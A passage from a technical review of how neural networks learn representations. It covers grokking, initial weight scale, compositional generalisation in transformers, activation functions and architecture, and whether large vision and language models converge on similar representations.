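The study shows that a network can fit the training data and contain a correct algorithm but still give wrong answers on longer sequences. Removing the added vector did not always prevent this, since most networks without it also failed on long sequences when counting modulo 3. The study is not a direct counterexample to van Rossem and Saxe's theory, because it is small and its networks are linear in the hidden vector, so they lack the flexible recurrent map that the theory assumes.

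## Modular arithmetic and composite functions: transformers that memorise or generalise

The recurrent network learned parity by merging the representations of sequences that required the same outputs from then on. Most language models are transformers, which have no recurrent map, so it isn't obvious that the same explanation applies to them.

A transformer gives each token in a sequence (a word or a number, for example) a vector called its embedding, and each layer then updates these vectors. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn the vector of token i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer then adds the following sum to token i, usually after multiplying it by one more matrix:

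Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1 for each token i and together form the attention matrix. A fully connected network then transforms each token's vector separately.

### Looking for mergers in a one-layer transformer

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96, in which numbers wrap around so that 5 − 7 = 94. They used 40% of the 9,216 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The two-point theory predicts that if the initial weights are small, the hidden vectors of the 96 problems that share each answer will end up close together.

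They counted states every 250 epochs, again treating vectors within a fixed distance of each other as one state. The hidden layer showed no clear mergers, and its number of states kept rising in a second run on modular addition. But the number of states in the attention matrix rose and then fell, much as it had in the recurrent network. This pattern was fainter in the value vectors and absent from the key vectors.

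This is weak support for the theory, because the attention matrix shows where information comes from, not what it is. If a network gave equal weight to both numbers in every addition problem, all 9,216 problems would have the same attention pattern, even though they have 96 different answers. The number of attention patterns may therefore fall only because the network has stopped varying its attention unnecessarily. Van Rossem and Saxe counted the states but did not report which problems had merged.

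The hidden-layer result is not strong evidence against the theory either. The cutoff was 1.25 times the largest initial distance, so the count of states starts at one by construction, and a much larger or smaller cutoff gave either one state or the maximum number at every check. Problems with the same answer could have moved much closer to one another than to other problems and still have counted as separate states. The paper also doesn't give the initial weight scale for this network.

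Transformers also weaken the link between small weights and small distances. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard length, so shrinking the whole vector doesn't change the normalised result. Small weights can still bring representations closer together, because the attention update is multiplied by two more weight matrices than the token's own vector. Making all the weights 10 times smaller therefore makes the update 100 times smaller relative to that vector.

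### Grokking and structured embeddings

Van Rossem and Saxe took the subtraction task from the 2022 paper in which Power and colleagues first described grokking. In that paper, small transformers fitted their arithmetic training problems, did badly on new ones for a long time, and then learned to solve those too.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explained how such a network can generalise. They studied a simple network that adds the embeddings of two numbers, E_i + E_j, and passes the result to a decoder. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, a network that answers 6 + 8 correctly must also answer 5 + 9 correctly, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training set.

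Training creates such equalities. If a decoder fits the training set and never gives two different inputs the same output, problems with the same answer must have the same summed embedding. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 then makes the embeddings of 0, 1 and 2 equally spaced, and training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 does the same for 1, 2 and 3. Then E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2, so a network also trained on 1 + 2 gets 0 + 3 right.

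Liu and colleagues modelled the dynamics by assuming that training pulls together the summed embeddings of problems with the same answer. For the numbers 0 to 9, the model predicted that training would force the embeddings to be equally spaced only if the training set contained more than about 40% of the possible sums, and this matched experiments.

This is close to van Rossem and Saxe's account of mergers, and it adds a reason, missing from the two-point theory, why mergers among training examples should affect unseen ones. Different problems share the same embeddings, so moving one problem's representation also moves others. This reason depends on the architecture, because an encoder that could place each problem independently would have no such constraint.

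Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rates. The network memorised when the decoder learned fast and the embeddings slowly, and the best results came when the embeddings learned moderately faster than the decoder. The direction of this effect is consistent with the two-point theory, in which a higher effective learning rate for the encoder makes an exact merger more likely. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, the embeddings showed no visible structure while the network was memorising and formed a circle when it generalised. Weight decay in the decoder shortened the delay before generalisation, and strong dropout removed it. These experiments did not test the effect of the initial weight scale.

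### How initial scale changes the delay

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the delay is the time a network takes to leave the lazy regime. In the paper's main example, the target is a quadratic function of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, whereas one that learns features needs on the order of D. With a training set between these sizes, a lazy network first fits the examples with its initial features and does badly on new ones. Its features change later, and the test loss falls.

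The delay grew with the output multiplier α and disappeared when α was small. It also depended on the initial weight scale σ, through the product σ²α, so doubling the initial weights had the same effect as multiplying α by four. Kumar and colleagues also found grokking in a two-layer network trained on modular addition with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and its weights grew during training. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

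They then trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with weight decay and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. The delay almost vanished at α = 0.15. They changed only α in this test, so the result is indirect evidence about the initial weights of transformers. It also supports rich training in general more than the smooth-map theory, because they did not measure whether problems with the same answer had similar hidden vectors.

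Later work has mostly refined this picture. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. *Position* (2025), which explains grokking with simple linear models, emphasises the size of the initial weights relative to the targets, so either smaller weights or larger targets should shorten the delay. The two-point formula behaves the same way, because the random start matters only if A_high is large compared with A_low, and A_low grows with the target gap. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

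Lazy training may not be the only cause of delayed generalisation. The recurrent network in the parity experiments started from small weights and still memorised its training sequences before it generalised.

### Combining operations the network has seen separately

In grokking experiments, a small initial scale mainly changes when a network generalises. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the initial scale can also change what the network learns. Each input contained a number followed by two operations, along with irrelevant numbers. The operations were +5, +1, −2 and −8. For example, the answer for 23, +5, +1 was 29.

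There are 16 ordered pairs of operations. The training data left out −8 followed by −2 and deliberately mislabelled −2 followed by −8, training the network to subtract 6 instead of 10. On the omitted pair, a network that applies the two operations separately should subtract 10, while one that ignores their order should subtract 6.

Networks with small initial weights tended to subtract 10, while those with larger ones tended to subtract 6. In part of the range, nearly 100% of answers matched subtracting 6. Deeper networks with very large initial weights made errors even on pairs from the training set. GPT-2, an early language model design, showed the same trend over four runs. For the main comparison, however, Zhang and colleagues trained each network at nine learning rates and kept the best score for each of the two answers, so the results show what is possible at a given initial scale more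 than what is typical.

They describe subtracting 6 as memorisation, which seems too harsh. Every other pair in the training set gives the same answer in either order, so it is reasonable to infer that the omitted pair does too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, removed this ambiguity by leaving both orders of −2 and −8 out of the training set. They set the standard deviation of the initial weights to 1/n^γ, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The table gives one example of each kind of result, with the standard deviation calculated for a layer with 400 inputs.

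| γ | Standard deviation | New inputs, familiar pairs | Omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | poor | poor |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | good | poor |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | good | good |

A value of 0.5 is fairly ordinary, so the usual kind of generalisation didn't require unusually small initial weights. The network needed much smaller ones to combine operations in a new way.

### Do inputs with the same answer merge?

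The best evidence for the smooth-map account in transformers comes from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. They took a two-layer network with small initial weights and another with larger ones, and compared each network's hidden vectors for inputs with the same answer, such as 36, −2, −2 and 30, +1, +1, which both give 32. After the second attention step, these vectors were nearly parallel in the small-weight network but had low similarity in the other. Layer normalisation gives the vectors roughly the same length, so nearly parallel vectors are also close together. The two-point theory predicts this difference between small and large initial weights.

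The small-weight network also represented equal intermediate results similarly. For example, 38 followed by −8 and 29 followed by +1 both give 30. In the training set, these two sequences have the same target whenever the same operation follows them, which is the condition for a merger in the recurrent theory. Such a merger would explain the generalisation. If the network has learned that 29, +1, −2 gives 28, and it represents 38, −8 in the same way as 29, +1, it will also answer 28 for 38, −8, −2, even though it has never seen −8 followed by −2. The 2025 paper found high similarity between the representations of equal intermediate results only in the networks that could handle the omitted pairs.

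The embeddings fit this explanation too. In the small-weight networks, they formed an orderly pattern with steps of 3 and 4. Since x + 1 = (x − 4) + 5, a network that adds the vectors for a number and an operation can merge these two inputs only if the embeddings of numbers that differ by 4 always differ by the same vector. Comparing +1 with −2 gives the same requirement for numbers that differ by 3. Liu and colleagues made the same argument about a different task.

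These results are limited evidence for the smooth-map theory, which did not predict the distances numerically. Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, a preference for low complexity. In their networks with small initial weights, the incoming weights of many units pointed in only a few directions, a pattern they call condensation. They suggest that the weights need to grow less from their small initial values to learn four operations than to learn every pair separately. The two explanations are compatible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

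### Separating initial scale from weight decay

Zhang and colleagues used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 throughout their main comparison of initial scales. With their 2024 learning-rate schedule, this decay alone would shrink a weight by only about a tenth over training, whereas the initial weights in the table differ by a factor of 36. Initial scale therefore caused the differences between the networks, although the comparison can't show that small initial weights would be enough without decay.

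Raising the decay coefficient from 0.003 to as much as 0.3, with γ kept at 0.5, also improved accuracy on an omitted pair. Decay at 0.3 is strong enough to erase most of the initial weights, so it may have the same effect as starting with smaller weights. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, in language models with 180 million weights, strong decay brought the total size of the weights to a similar small value from every initial scale. With weak or no decay, the total size still depended on the initial scale.

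Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, varied initial scale and weight decay separately in a small two-layer transformer. The task used eight operations, each a random rearrangement of 16 symbols, and training included 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations. Small initial weights alone were not enough for the transformer to generalise in this task, since accuracy on the other pairs was between 13% and 17% at every initial scale without decay. A suitable amount of decay raised accuracy to 90%, but too much made it collapse again at all but the smaller scales.

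Networks with the smallest initial weights also did worse. All twelve networks that started at 1.1 times the ordinary scale of 1/√n reached at least 84%, but only eight of the twelve that started at half the ordinary scale exceeded 50%. Ali attributes this to limited training time, which could explain why the result differs from Zhang and colleagues' findings. Their 2024 networks started at about a sixth of the ordinary scale but trained for roughly 92,000 steps, compared with at most 20,000 in Ali's experiments.

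The timing of decay also mattered. Decay during only the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps left accuracy at 15%, while decay during only the next 5,000 raised it to 93%, about the same as decay throughout. These large effects are surprising because the paper's update rule would by itself shrink the weights by only about 6%. Ali did not find this dependence on timing in grokking on modular arithmetic, where constant decay worked better.

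Ali's explanation of these results challenges van Rossem and Saxe's suggestion that learning structure is the fastest way to fit the data. In a simplified model, the network can memorise each pair with a single matrix, but it needs the product of two matrices to learn the rule. Small initial weights slow the product much more than the single matrix, because each matrix in the product receives a gradient proportional to the other. The network therefore memorises first, and weight decay has to weaken the memorised solution before the rule can replace it. The calculation probably exaggerates the difference, since it assumes that growth continues at its initial rate, whereas a product grows faster as its weights grow. But it shows why the fastest solution can depend on architecture, since small initial weights can favour memorising if it uses fewer layers than the rule does.

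### Tests on language and other data

Zhang and colleagues also tried several more realistic tasks, but for three of them they changed initial scale and decay together. On COGS, which tests whether a model can interpret sentences with new structures, both settings gave over 99% accuracy on familiar structures with 20,000 training examples, but the setting with smaller initial weights and stronger decay did better on new ones. On PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, they compared γ = 0.5 and a decay of 0.01 with γ = 0.7 and a decay of 0.1. These results show that combining smaller initial weights with stronger decay helps, but they don't show which of the two changes matters.

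In their image generation test, they changed only the scale of the initial weights. They trained a diffusion model on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. When asked for a small red circle, which was not among the four, the model drew a triangle if it had started from the default weights and a circle if it had started from smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text and code, either from GitHub alone or from GitHub and Wikipedia. On both datasets, models with smaller initial weights reached lower perplexity, meaning they predicted the next token better. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens of GitHub data but only after about 30 billion of the mixture. The researchers take the earlier advantage on GitHub as a sign that small weights particularly help with reasoning, but the datasets differ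 in many ways besides how much reasoning they involve.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller initial weights consistently improved the training of language models, with the largest gains on reasoning tasks. It also found a critical scale that balances reasoning against ease of training, and two common training settings that limit the benefit of small initial weights. During training, the weights first condensed into simple structures and later expanded into richer ones.

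A language model may predict better for reasons other than having merged contexts that call for the same continuation. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) attributes the preference for reasoning to the distribution of targets that follow each token, which shapes the embeddings. This resembles van Rossem and Saxe's idea that targets determine which inputs end up close together, but it concerns the embeddings of individual tokens, a specific part of the transformer, rather than an encoder that can act as any smooth map.

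## Activation functions and architecture: what the theory leaves out

Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that many architectures have inductive biases that affect the learned representation. Their theory ignores these biases, though they expect the biases to interact with the effect it describes. The shallow network that could merge only one XOR pair was an extreme case, because its encoder could not produce the predicted distances. But a network's design can also change the representation when every network solves the task well.

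A network's design can enter the theory through the two effective learning rates. For small initial weights, these rates multiply every final squared distance by the same factor. They can therefore speed up learning or enlarge the whole representation, but they cannot change the relative distances between pairs or the angles, which depend only on ratios of distances. If each pair had its own constants, the theory could fit almost any pattern and would predict very little. The design can also affect the starting distances in A_high, but that term vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

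### Tanh follows the targets, ReLU keeps more of the inputs

Changing only the activation function can change the representation a network learns. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points, all about equally far apart, into two classes of two clusters each. In tanh networks, the hidden layer came to reflect mostly the two classes, as the two-point theory predicts for small initial weights. ReLU networks kept more of the clusters' original arrangement. During training, other groupings of the clusters became harder to decode from the tanh networks and easier to decode from the ReLU networks.

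The slope of the activation function explains this. Each input changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the slope at the weighted sum the unit receives. Suppose two perpendicular inputs have the same target, and a unit receives 0.5 from one and −0.1 from the other. With ReLU, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the unit learns only from the input that already activates it and becomes more specialised. With tanh, the slopes are 0.79 and 0.99, so the unit learns from both inputs, and slightly more from the one it responds to less, which evens out its responses.

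Alleman and colleagues tested this by capping ReLU at 1, so that its slope is zero for large sums as well as negative ones. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and, to varying degrees, in convolutional networks trained on photographs. But tanh networks became more like ReLU networks when the inputs were noisier, so the activation function alone does not determine the result.

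The main experiments fixed the outgoing weights at 1 or −1 and compared activation functions, not initial weight scales. They therefore do not directly test the prediction for small initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe's 20-layer network merged both XOR pairs with leaky ReLU, so depth and small weights can sometimes overcome ReLU's tendency to keep the input geometry.

### A theory of parallel concepts

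*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this difference. It studies four classes of image: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a "shape" direction, and doing the same for the blue images gives another. The paper defines abstraction as the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so it is 1 when they are parallel.

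Abstraction affects how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden layer, works in a new context. For example, a probe might learn to tell squares from circles using only red images and misclassify 2.3% of blue ones when abstraction is 1. Other things being equal, the paper's approximation gives an error rate on blue images of about 16% when abstraction is 0.5 and 50% when it is 0.

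Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can write each class average as a common centre plus

s **a** + c **b** + sc **e**,

where **a** is the effect of shape, **b** the effect of colour and **e** their interaction. Changing a circle to a square moves the representation by 2(**a** + **e**) if it is red and by 2(**a** − **e**) if it is blue. If **a** and **e** are at right angles, then

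abstraction = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖**e**‖²/‖**a**‖².

The theory assumes this kind of symmetry in the inputs, the targets and the initial representation. It also assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer, subject to a penalty 1/γ on their size. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the strength q of each component then follows

dq/dt = 2γ q s_x s_y/(1 + γq)²,

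where s_x and s_y are the strengths of that component in the inputs and the targets. At first q grows exponentially. Later it grows slowly, in proportion to √(s_x s_y), so ν approaches √(ν_x ν_y), the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and the targets. The two-point formula contains the same kind of mean, since its squared distance is proportional to ‖Δx‖‖Δy‖.

For example, with ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, abstraction is 0 in the inputs and 0.6 in the targets, and it ends at 0.33 in the hidden layer. Adding hidden layers brings abstraction in the last one closer to its value in the targets. If all layers start with equal gains, it ends at 0.48 with three hidden layers and 0.55 with nine.

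Initial scale affects the path of training in this theory, but not the endpoint. The penalty on the output weights makes the hidden layer keep growing until its random start no longer matters. When the initial weights are small, the component with the largest product s_x s_y grows long before the others. If shape has a larger product than the interaction, the hidden layer represents shape with almost no interaction for a period, and abstraction is close to 1. This period lengthens with the logarithm of 1/scale. A network with small initial weights, trained for an ordinary length of time, can therefore look almost perfectly abstract even if abstraction would fall with further training.

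Yang and colleagues checked these predictions in small ResNets trained on pictures of coloured cubes and spheres. Abstraction peaked higher with smaller initial weights, ended higher in deeper networks, and increased from layer to layer. These networks used convolution, ReLU and AdamW, none of which the linear theory includes, so the effects of depth and initial scale seem to carry over between designs.

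### Where ReLU departs from the linear theory

The endpoint varies more with the activation function. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues found that the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, gives roughly the linear result. With ReLU, the endpoint depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. The difference is clearest when the targets contain no interaction (ν_y = 0), because a linear network then always reaches an abstraction of 1. The table shows values from their formula for ReLU, assuming that shape and colour are equally strong.

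| ν_x | Abstraction in the inputs | Final abstraction, linear | Final abstraction, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.7 | −0.46 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | −0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| 6.5 | −0.73 | 1 | −0.33 |

No choice of effective learning rates could make the last two columns agree, because rescaling a representation does not change its angles. But ReLU differs from the linear result here only when the inputs vary more with the interaction than with shape. In a milder example with leaky ReLU, ν_x = 0.6 and ν_y = 0.1, the predicted endpoint is 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a linear network.

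The ReLU column describes the sums that units receive, before they apply the activation function. Applying it changes abstraction too. Suppose a unit receives sa + cb, where a and b are numbers, so that there is no interaction. After an activation function f, changing a circle to a square changes the unit's activation by

f(a + b) − f(b − a) for red, and f(a − b) − f(−a − b) for blue.

Tanh and the error function satisfy f(−z) = −f(z), which makes the two changes equal, so abstraction stays perfect. With ReLU and a = b = 1, the changes are 2 and 0. Averaging over many ReLU units, with a and b drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, gives an abstraction of 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, down from 1.

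This may explain part of what Alleman and colleagues saw. Their clusters were about equally far apart, which corresponds to ν_x = 1. In one version of the task, each cluster had two labels, like shape and colour. For that version, the theory of Yang and colleagues predicts that abstraction before the ReLU will eventually be perfect, but Alleman and colleagues measured the hidden layer after the ReLU.

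### Removing the nonlinearity from trained models

Yang and colleagues proved more generally that, in very wide layers, neither the error function nor leaky ReLU can increase abstraction that is already positive. To see whether this applies to large trained models, they removed the activation function from a single transformer block and measured abstraction just after that block. Both models they tested use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

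The first model tested was DINOv3, a vision transformer with 24 blocks, using 4,000 pictures of cubes and spheres. Removing GELU increased or preserved the abstraction of shape at every layer. In the unmodified model, abstraction also rose through the layers, as the depth result predicts.

In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model with 35 blocks, the concepts were translations from one language to another, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Abstraction was the average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised abstraction for all 18 concepts, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. A probe trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest improved from 94.4% to 95.3% on average. It got worse only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

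These effects are consistent but small, and the block's output also includes information that bypasses the activation function. Weakening the block in some other way would help check whether the effects come from removing the nonlinearity. The experiment also tests only what an activation function does to an existing representation. It doesn't show how GELU affected training, or whether either model's initial weights were small enough for the two-point theory to apply.

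### Recurrent networks with shared dynamics and different geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of recurrent designs. It combined four designs, including the plain recurrent network and the LSTM (which has gates that control what it remembers), with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four penalties on large weights. With 30 random starts for each combination, this gave 2,880 networks per task. The networks learned to remember three binary signals, produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, or add up one of two noisy signals depending on context.

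All the networks reached low error, but their representations clustered by architecture and activation function. The similarity measure was based on linear fits, which ignore stretching, so differences in overall scale cannot explain the clusters. In the context task, some trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

The networks were more alike in how their hidden vectors changed over a sequence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, where the hidden vector stays constant if the input does. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three binary signals, with unstable fixed points between them that directed the hidden vector from one memory to another. The fixed points were connected in nearly the same pattern in every design. However, the researchers discarded networks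 with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, which removed some of the variation. In the context task, the pattern of fixed points still differed between tanh and ReLU networks.

Van Rossem and Saxe cite this study as evidence that networks can share computational structure even when their exact representations differ. But their theory predicts distances between representations, and the geometry of the representations varied most between these designs.

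In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) argue that the geometric differences can reflect different ways of solving a task. Their networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on context. ReLU and sigmoid networks (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) suppressed the units that carried the irrelevant signal. Tanh networks instead pushed those units to the flat top of the tanh curve, where further input has no effect. The two solutions gave similar answers on the training range, but when the irrelevant signal was much stronger than in training, it biased the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not the tanh networks.

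Sigmoid is flat at both ends, like tanh and the capped ReLU of Alleman and colleagues, yet here it behaved like ReLU. In two other tasks, sigmoid networks were often as different from ReLU networks as from tanh ones, so which activation functions behave alike depends on the task. Tolmachev and Engel also scaled the initial recurrent weights so that their largest eigenvalue had size 1.2, which is large enough to amplify some signals. Some differences in geometry were present before training, and training enlarged them. The results therefore show that design matters under common settings, but not how much of its effect would remain with small initial weights.

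Other comparisons found smaller effects of the activation function. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) lists several studies of recurrent networks trained to predict their inputs in which changing the activation function made no notable difference. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026), ReLU and sigmoid versions of 64 three-unit networks matched in 99.4% of cases in how well they could compute each of 256 functions. However, this result concerns what the networks can compute, not their geometry.

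Some differences between activation functions also appear only at the level of individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studied networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, separate groups of units served different tasks. Tanh networks showed a similar division only after a rotation or another linear transformation of the hidden layer. A rotation preserves every distance, so a difference that a rotation removes is not necessarily evidence against the two-point theory.

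### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, which is called weight sharing. Each application covers only a small window, which is called locality. Both properties restrict the smooth maps that the encoder can reach.

Suppose an image contains a cross or a circle, on the left or on the right, and the target is 1 for a cross on the left and 0 for the other three images. For small initial weights, the two-point formula predicts that the representations of the two left-hand images will separate and those of the two right-hand images will merge. A stack of convolutional layers cannot do both, because moving the input moves the activations without otherwise changing them, apart from edge effects. The cross and the circle must therefore be equally far apart on both sides. Later layers without shared weights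 can treat the sides differently. If the encoder ends by averaging over all positions, the left and right crosses merge despite their different targets, and the network cannot fit the data.

Weight sharing also affects which inputs influence each other during training. A gradient step on the left-hand cross changes the shared kernel, and so the response to the right-hand cross. In a fully connected first layer, the same step leaves the weights from dark pixels on the right unchanged. The two-point formula treats two non-overlapping crosses as very different inputs because they are far apart in pixel space, even though a convolutional network learns about them together.

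As an example of the effect of locality, suppose the target is the XOR of two pixels 20 positions apart in a row. With kernels three pixels wide, a unit in layer n covers 2n + 1 pixels, so no unit depends on both pixels before layer 10. In those earlier layers, if changing the first pixel moves the representation by a squared distance F and changing the second moves it by G, then changing both moves it by F + G, because different units respond to each pixel. Inputs with the same target differ in both pixels, so they are further apart than inputs with different targets, which differ in only one. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it holds for any activation function and initial weights.

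Vision transformers divide an image into patches and apply the same weights to every patch, but a single attention layer can combine information from any two patches. They also normally add a vector to each patch to mark its position, so they can treat left and right differently from the start. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that one attention head can efficiently find the few inputs that determine a parity, while a fully connected network with equivalent parameters cannot.

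These restrictions don't necessarily produce very different representations of natural images. Van Rossem and Saxe cite studies of convolutional networks and vision transformers as evidence that the training data may matter more than the network's design. The pictures of cubes and spheres that Yang and colleagues used allow a rough comparison. Abstraction rose through the layers of both the small ResNets and DINOv3, but the models also differed in size, training data and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

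Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) compare architectures theoretically in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They argue that networks with small initial weights often learn in stages, each adding one or a few effective units. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a kernel in a convolutional network and a head in an attention layer. All these networks learn simple solutions first, but what counts as simple depends on the architecture, because a function that needs only one attention head may need many kernels.

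The equations of learning can also differ between architectures. In linear fully connected and convolutional networks, small weights grow at a rate proportional to their size, and the data determine which directions grow fastest. In linear attention, which leaves out the exponential weighting, they grow at a rate closer to their size squared. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009 and grow proportionally, the second has reached 0.9 when the first reaches 1. If each grows at a rate equal to its size squared, the second has reached only 0.08. Random differences between attention heads therefore determine which one learns first, and adding heads shortens the plateaus, whereas adding units to a linear fully connected network hardly changes them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both effects of width in simulations. The two-point equations always start with proportional growth when the initial weights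 are small, so no constant τ_h and τ_y can reproduce the behaviour of linear attention.

Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that gradient descent may provide some of what representation learning needs without help from the architecture. Work on simplicity gives the architecture a larger role. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that a strong bias toward simple functions depends on ReLU-like activation functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that networks can show this bias before any training, and identifies tasks where a different bias works better than ReLU's.

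Networks with different designs can still learn to use the same feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the simplest feature. The two-point theory doesn't predict this agreement either. If every training image is a red square or a blue circle, the formula gives the same distance between the two classes whether the network uses colour or shape, and it doesn't determine how the network would classify a red circle.

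## Large vision and language models: how far representations agree, and why

Large trained models often differ in architecture, training data and objective. If their representations still agree, the cause must be more general than a shared design. The best-known claim that they do agree is from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They surveyed earlier reports of similar representations and found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike. They suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

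### Comparing pictures with captions

A vision model and a language model cannot take the same input, so the comparison uses captioned pictures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated it with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 combinations of vision and language model. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and, for its caption, the ten nearest captions in the language model. The neighbour overlap is the average share of the ten that the two lists have in common, matching pictures to their captions. Two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

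The two-point theory does not predict such agreement. For small initial weights, the distances it predicts between representations depend on the gaps between inputs and between targets, and vision and language models differ in both their inputs and their targets. To predict agreement, the theory would need an extra assumption, such as that pictures and captions have similar patterns of gaps.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the distances instead of only the nearest neighbours. Let K_A be the matrix of dot products between every pair of hidden vectors in model A, after centring, and K_B the same for model B. Then

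CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

which is 1 if the two sets of points match up to a rotation and an overall scale.

Unrelated models score above zero on CKA. If each model assigned d independent random numbers to each of n inputs, the expected score would be about d/(n + d). The models that Gröger and colleagues compared had between 0.19 and 8 hidden units per input, which would give chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions than they have hidden units, so their chance scores are lower, but wider models can still score higher by chance. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers from the two models, and deeper models have more pairs.

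Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the new zero. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models therefore increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

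Models can agree without showing a trend if their level of agreement is constant. Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the corrected zero depends on the layer where the chance level is highest, even if the best match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of four families.

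However, they also found that the trend depends on how the hidden vectors are prepared. When they used plain length normalisation instead of the original preparation for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Some families also have only three sizes. It is therefore still unclear whether distances converge as models grow, and even the trend in neighbours is less certain than the shuffling test suggests.

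Two models could agree on the order of the distances but disagree on their sizes, for instance if one stretched large distances more. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple model when two networks learn the same relationships with different objectives. But it explains almost none of the gap between the pretrained vision and language models. Replacing a straight-line fit between the two sets of squared distances with the best-fitting increasing curve explained at most about another 0.1% of the discrepancy.

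### How close is close?

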